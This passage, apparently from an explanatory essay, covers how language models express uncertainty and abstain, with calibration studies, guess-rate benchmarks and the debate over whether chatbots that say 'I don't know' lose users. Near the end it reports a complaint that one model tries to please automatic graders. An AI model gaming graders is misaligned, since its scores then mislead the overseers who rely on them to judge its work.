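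*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method. The model writes an answer and gives each sentence a confidence score. Training rewards scores that match the model's own certainty, which the researchers estimate from how consistent its repeated answers are, as in the tests by Liu and Cohan. Separate rewards for accuracy and for confidence that matches the facts discourage answers that are consistently vague or consistently wrong.

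The "metacognitive" part asks the model to predict what share of its confidence scores will match. If it predicts *F* and the true share is *G*, it gets a mark of

*Z* = 1 − (*F* − *G*)².

When an answer's scores match better than average, training multiplies the matching part of the learning signal by 1 + *Z*. The multiplier is 1.84 if the model predicts 90% when the true share is 50%, and 2 if it predicts correctly. Good answers therefore count slightly more when the model judged them accurately. Liu and colleagues report that this improves results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

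A second model then rewrites the answer, replacing the numbers with suitable hedges. A company can change the style of the hedges for different users without repeating the expensive training. In human evaluations, the rewritten hedges beat those of the strongest earlier method 96% of the time on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. But the evaluations compared two ways of expressing uncertainty, so they don't show that people would prefer hedged answers to answers without hedges.

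### When errors cost more

A model's honest report of its confidence is of limited use if the model doesn't act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, up to 100. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% confident when the penalty is 10 points, and more than 99% confident when the penalty is 100.

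The models hardly reacted. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, they kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The table shows average scores on that exam for penalties of 10 or more, scaled by the size of the penalty. The last column shows what the models would have scored if the researchers had applied the threshold rule to their stated confidence:

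| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The rule recovers most of the loss, so the models' stated confidence contained useful information that they weren't using. But even with the rule, none of the ten models scored above zero, which is what abstaining on every question would have scored. The models were too confident as well as too willing to answer, and applying a rule from outside corrects only the second problem.

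Other evidence shows that models can use their confidence to decide when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. In Google's Gemma 3, the researchers also altered the internal activity that corresponds to confidence. The model abstained less when they raised it and more when they lowered it.

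The two studies asked for abstention in different ways. Kumaran and colleagues told the models that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". They still had to leave out a fifth model, a version of Llama 3.1, because it abstained only 4% of the time. In a later round they stated a confidence threshold, and the models adjusted how often they abstained as it changed. Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty, so their models had to work out the threshold. The results could also differ because of the choice of models and questions, but a developer who knows the penalty for an error can avoid the problem by calculating the threshold and giving it to the model.

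## What AI companies do about "I don't know"

Developers can get a model to abstain more often, but a company with a popular chatbot may not want to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed scoring models so that guessing no longer improves their scores. Soon after, in September 2025, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield replied in The Conversation with *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing argued that people used to confident answers would soon abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries.

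### What the argument assumes

Xing's conclusion follows only if ChatGPT would decline to answer about that many queries, users would mind losing those answers more than they valued avoiding errors, and rival chatbots would still answer the same questions. Xing also thinks that working out how sure a model is would cost too much.

Xing calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the paper's analysis of uncertain facts in training data. Kalai and colleagues imagine using a language model to sort an even mixture of true and false statements. They prove that the share of false statements a model writes is at least about twice the share it sorts wrongly, so a model that sorted 10% wrongly would write at least about 20% false statements. Facts without a pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, are the hardest to sort. In the paper's example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only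 once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

That example is about obscure facts and a model that hasn't yet learned to abstain or look things up, so it doesn't show what share of ChatGPT's queries would go unanswered. If a quarter of all queries ask for a fact, and the assistant can't answer a fifth of those, it would decline 5% of queries. To reach 30%, it would have to decline every factual question and some requests that don't ask for a fact.

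Xing's evidence that users would leave comes from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City. People engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with displays that looked confident, even when the confident readings proved wrong. The article gives no figures. People may also have had other reasons to pay less attention, because the system flagged uncertainty during bad weather or while technicians were calibrating the equipment. The chatbot experiments described earlier support a milder version of the claim, since first-person doubt lowered approval somewhat, but participants had no rival to switch to.

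People in and around the industry disagree about what customers want. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, argued in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) that chatbots could show how confident they are, but that their makers have no real incentive to add this. "Accuracy costs money," Sanders said. "Being helpful drives adoption." By contrast, *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that there is a huge market for a chatbot that doesn't make things up. The two views may concern different customers. The newsletter's market includes companies that can't yet trust AI with serious work, while much of ChatGPT's audience is people asking questions for themselves.

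### What extra abstentions replace

OpenAI has published one comparison that helps to show what users would lose. When they announced their paper, Kalai and colleagues gave results for two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row is calculated from the others:

| Result | GPT-5-thinking-mini (newer) | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no specific answer | 52% | 1% |
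| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right when it did answer | 46% | 24% |

The newer model abstained on 51 more questions in every 100, giving 49 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones. If both models could answer the same questions correctly, nearly all of the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers. But the newer model may be able to answer more questions correctly, in which case it also abstained on some that it could have got right and the older model could not.

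o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on a test that counts only right answers. A user who knew all the results would almost certainly prefer GPT-5-thinking-mini, but users see every "I don't know" and only some of the errors. If they discovered every error, an error would have to annoy them only slightly more than an abstention for GPT-5-thinking-mini to please them more. If they discovered a quarter of the errors, they would notice about 12 fewer errors but 51 more abstentions, so a discovered error would have to annoy them more than four times as much as an abstention. Xing could therefore be right about users' reactions even though nearly all the answers users lost were wrong.

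Some users would immediately be grateful for a model that admits it doesn't know. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes a Stanford mathematics professor who spent a year trying an unsolved problem on OpenAI's models. Earlier models gave wrong solutions, and the latest one at the time admitted it couldn't solve it. A mathematician has to check each proposed proof, so the admission saves hours of work. Someone who asks for a minor actor's birthday may never check the answer, and so wouldn't notice any benefit.

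SimpleQA questions are also much harder for a model to answer from memory than most of what people ask a chatbot, so the 52% abstention rate doesn't mean that ChatGPT users would see an abstention about half the time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wants an unsure model to use outside tools, ask for help, or stop. A successful search would remove the need to abstain. The comparison doesn't include data on how people reacted to the two models.

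### What the companies' rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to admit doubt but warn against admitting too much. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong dose of medication.

The rule is easy to override, however. The spec has five levels of authority, and guidelines are the lowest. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the February 2025 version made "Express uncertainty" a guideline and put the rules against lying and factual errors one level higher. Users and developers can override those higher rules only by explicitly saying so, but a guideline can also give way to context or to a user's history. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Similarly, a user who asks for one-word answers, or who has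 complained about caveats before, might get fewer hedges without asking the assistant to hide its doubts.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can change these defaults too. OpenAI gives them broad freedom, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". A product that declines too many questions could well lose users to competitors, since users notice when they don't get an answer. Guessing is less likely to drive users away if they can't spot the errors.

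In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also treats excessive warnings, disclaimers and caveats as a failure of helpfulness. Anthropic's guide for developers on reducing made-up answers recommends letting the model say "I don't know", according to Axios. OpenAI's developer guide has a section on how much accuracy is "good enough" for business and technical purposes.

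These documents show what the companies want their products to do, which can differ from what the products actually do. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the spec. The spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, yet OpenAI's strongest public model often guesses.

### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and ten wrong, and declines the other 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10% of its responses were wrong. "Guess rate" is a better name, because the figure measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer.

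The guess rates in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The other columns are calculated from the company's accuracy figures and net scores (right answers minus wrong ones):

| Model | Guess rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
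|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Gemini 4 Argon left about half of these questions without a full answer, and Claude Opus 5.5 about one in six. Out of every 100 questions, Opus got 17 more right than Argon and 15 more wrong. Opus may be able to answer more questions correctly, or Argon may not have answered some that it would have got right. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct, because Artificial Analysis didn't report how Argon would have scored if forced to guess.

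Guess rates also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported rates of 15% for Argon and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the September version of the test. On the October version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, the rates were 4% and 50%. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than the exact gaps between them.

The test covers only one way of expressing doubt. A model that answered "It's probably 1912, but check" would presumably be marked wrong if the year was 1913, just like a model that stated 1912 flatly. So a high guess rate doesn't show whether a model hedges its guesses.

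### Whether rivals would keep guessing

Xing's argument is strongest if every other chatbot answers the questions ChatGPT declines, but Google's models have begun to guess less. Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, had a guess rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the next version's rate was about 50%, 38 points lower. Argon then lowered the rate to 15% on the September test.

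Argon also got five fewer questions right in every 100 than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Together, these figures imply that, per 100 questions, Argon abstained on about 20 more, gave about 15 fewer wrong answers and lost five right ones. That is a larger loss of right answers than in OpenAI's comparison, where 51 extra abstentions came with two fewer right answers, though in both cases most of the lost answers were wrong. Google released the model with this trade-off, whether it was intended or a side effect of other training.

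OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, from a rate of 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. So a company whose models abstain more faces some rivals whose models guess, as Xing assumes, but not all of its rivals' models do.

Reviewers have started to give models credit for abstaining. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presents Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate was lower. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) names Carbon's rise from 4% to 11% as one of the model's weaknesses. Carbon came first on Artificial Analysis's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, even though Claude Opus 5.5 gave more right answers. A company that wants good reviews now has some reason to make its models abstain, which it didn't have when the main tests counted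 only right answers.

### Whether doubt costs too much to compute

Xing argues that an assistant costs more to run if it estimates how sure it is, because it has to consider several possible answers. That is true of some methods. A system that answered each question once and then ten more times to check whether the answers agreed would do about 11 times the work.

Before Xing's article appeared, Kalai and colleagues argued in announcing their paper that being calibrated can take much less computation than being accurate. A small model with no ability in Māori can output "I don't know" when someone asks a question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate whether it has enough to answer. The argument concerns how hard it is for a model to detect its limits, and it doesn't establish what running a chatbot for millions of people costs. But a model trained to abstain doesn't need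 to answer every question 11 times.

Current prices don't suggest that abstaining is especially expensive. In October, Artificial Analysis calculated each model's cost per task across its main set of tests. Argon cost $7.68 and Carbon $7.76. Of the two models with a 50% guess rate, GPT-6 Astra cost less, at $6.25, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost more, at $10.04. These figures cover all kinds of tasks, including long programming jobs, so they don't isolate the cost of estimating confidence. They do show that a company can sell a model that rarely guesses at an ordinary price.

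### Why user numbers can't settle the question

Comparing these rates with the size of each company's audience could support either view of what users want. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. OpenAI has the larger audience and its models guess more, which could suggest that users want confident answers. But Google's audience grew while its models were guessing less, so users may value honesty.

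Neither conclusion follows. A person who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but usually not as a weekly one, so the two totals measure different things. Most of the people counted also hadn't used the models in the table. According to Huxiu, Google had opened Argon to paying users only about two weeks before Alphabet announced its total and hadn't given a date for Carbon's public release. Google was still working on a smaller version of Carbon that it could afford to offer to a billion people, and that version may have a different guess rate. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after both totals.

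The companies also differ in other ways that affect which app people open. Google can offer its assistant to people who already use its phones and search engine, and ChatGPT had a long head start. Prices, speed, image tools and habit matter too. Even if every user had the tested model, four models from three companies would be far too few to separate the effect of guessing from these other factors.

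People's opinions of individual models are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a high guess rate evidently doesn't guarantee approval. But the complaints it describes are that the model misjudges what users want and tries to please automatic graders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". He didn't mention hedging, and a model can be unpleasant to work with however much it hedges.

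### Where customers pay for fewer guesses

Businesses have clearer reasons to pay for an assistant that abstains, because a made-up answer can cost them money. Amazon Web Services sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails to companies that build AI products, and says it can catch more than 75% of hallucinated responses, Axios reports. When a product blocks an answer instead of correcting it, the user in effect gets "I don't know". The 75% figure doesn't show how many right answers the filter also blocks. If a product answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, a filter that caught 75% of the errors and wrongly blocked 5% of the right answers would stop about 38 errors and 48 right answers.

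Lawyers can face penalties for citing cases that don't exist. The legal expert Damien Charlotin counted more than 30 instances in May 2025 of lawyers using evidence that contained AI hallucinations. The legal AI company Harvey has since worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of 120 legal tasks. According to Artificial Analysis, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A system therefore gains nothing by inventing a case to fill a gap, but it may also fail the task if it leaves the gap. The scoring therefore discourages guessing more clearly than it encourages abstention.

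A customer-service chatbot speaks for the company that runs it. Air Canada's chatbot, mentioned in *New sources of inaccuracy*, wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. The airline would have done better with a bot that said it wasn't sure and linked to the policy. The usual risk is different for a general chatbot, because users rarely win compensation for its bad advice.

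The same article describes how Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, made up parts of transcripts of medical conversations. A doctor who reads a transcript later can't tell an invented sentence from a real one, but could easily deal with a gap marked "unclear". Here a hedge takes almost nothing away from the user, since the invented words were worse than a gap.

Other customers are happy with guesses. Jasper sells AI software that helps marketing firms write pitches, and its president, Shane Orlick, told Fortune (2023) that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave customers ideas for stories they would never have thought of. Someone who asks for ten slogans doesn't want a model that declines to write some of them. The same general assistant serves both this customer and the lawyer, which is one reason OpenAI lets the context of a request override its default on uncertainty.

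These examples show that some companies think fewer guesses will help them sell, but they don't include sales figures for the same product with and without abstention, so they can't show that the companies are right. Anthropic's warning against needless caveats suggests that it also sees too much hedging as a problem, but the constitution doesn't include data on how many customers complained or whether any left.

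### No public test on real users

No public field experiment links hedging or abstention to user retention or revenue. The companies may well have run such tests privately. They have published how often their models answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline to answer, and how they want the models to behave.

OpenAI could fairly easily run the kind of randomized experiment described earlier. The Model Spec has a "system" level of instructions that the company can vary by product or type of user, so it could make the same model abstain more readily for some accounts than for others. Comparing use before and after OpenAI replaces a model, which it does every few months, wouldn't isolate the effect of abstaining. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more than o4-mini, but it also differed in speed, style and ability, so any of these could have caused a change in use after the switch.

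A test of only a week would favour Xing's side of the argument, because users would see every extra abstention but would have learned of few of the errors those abstentions had prevented.
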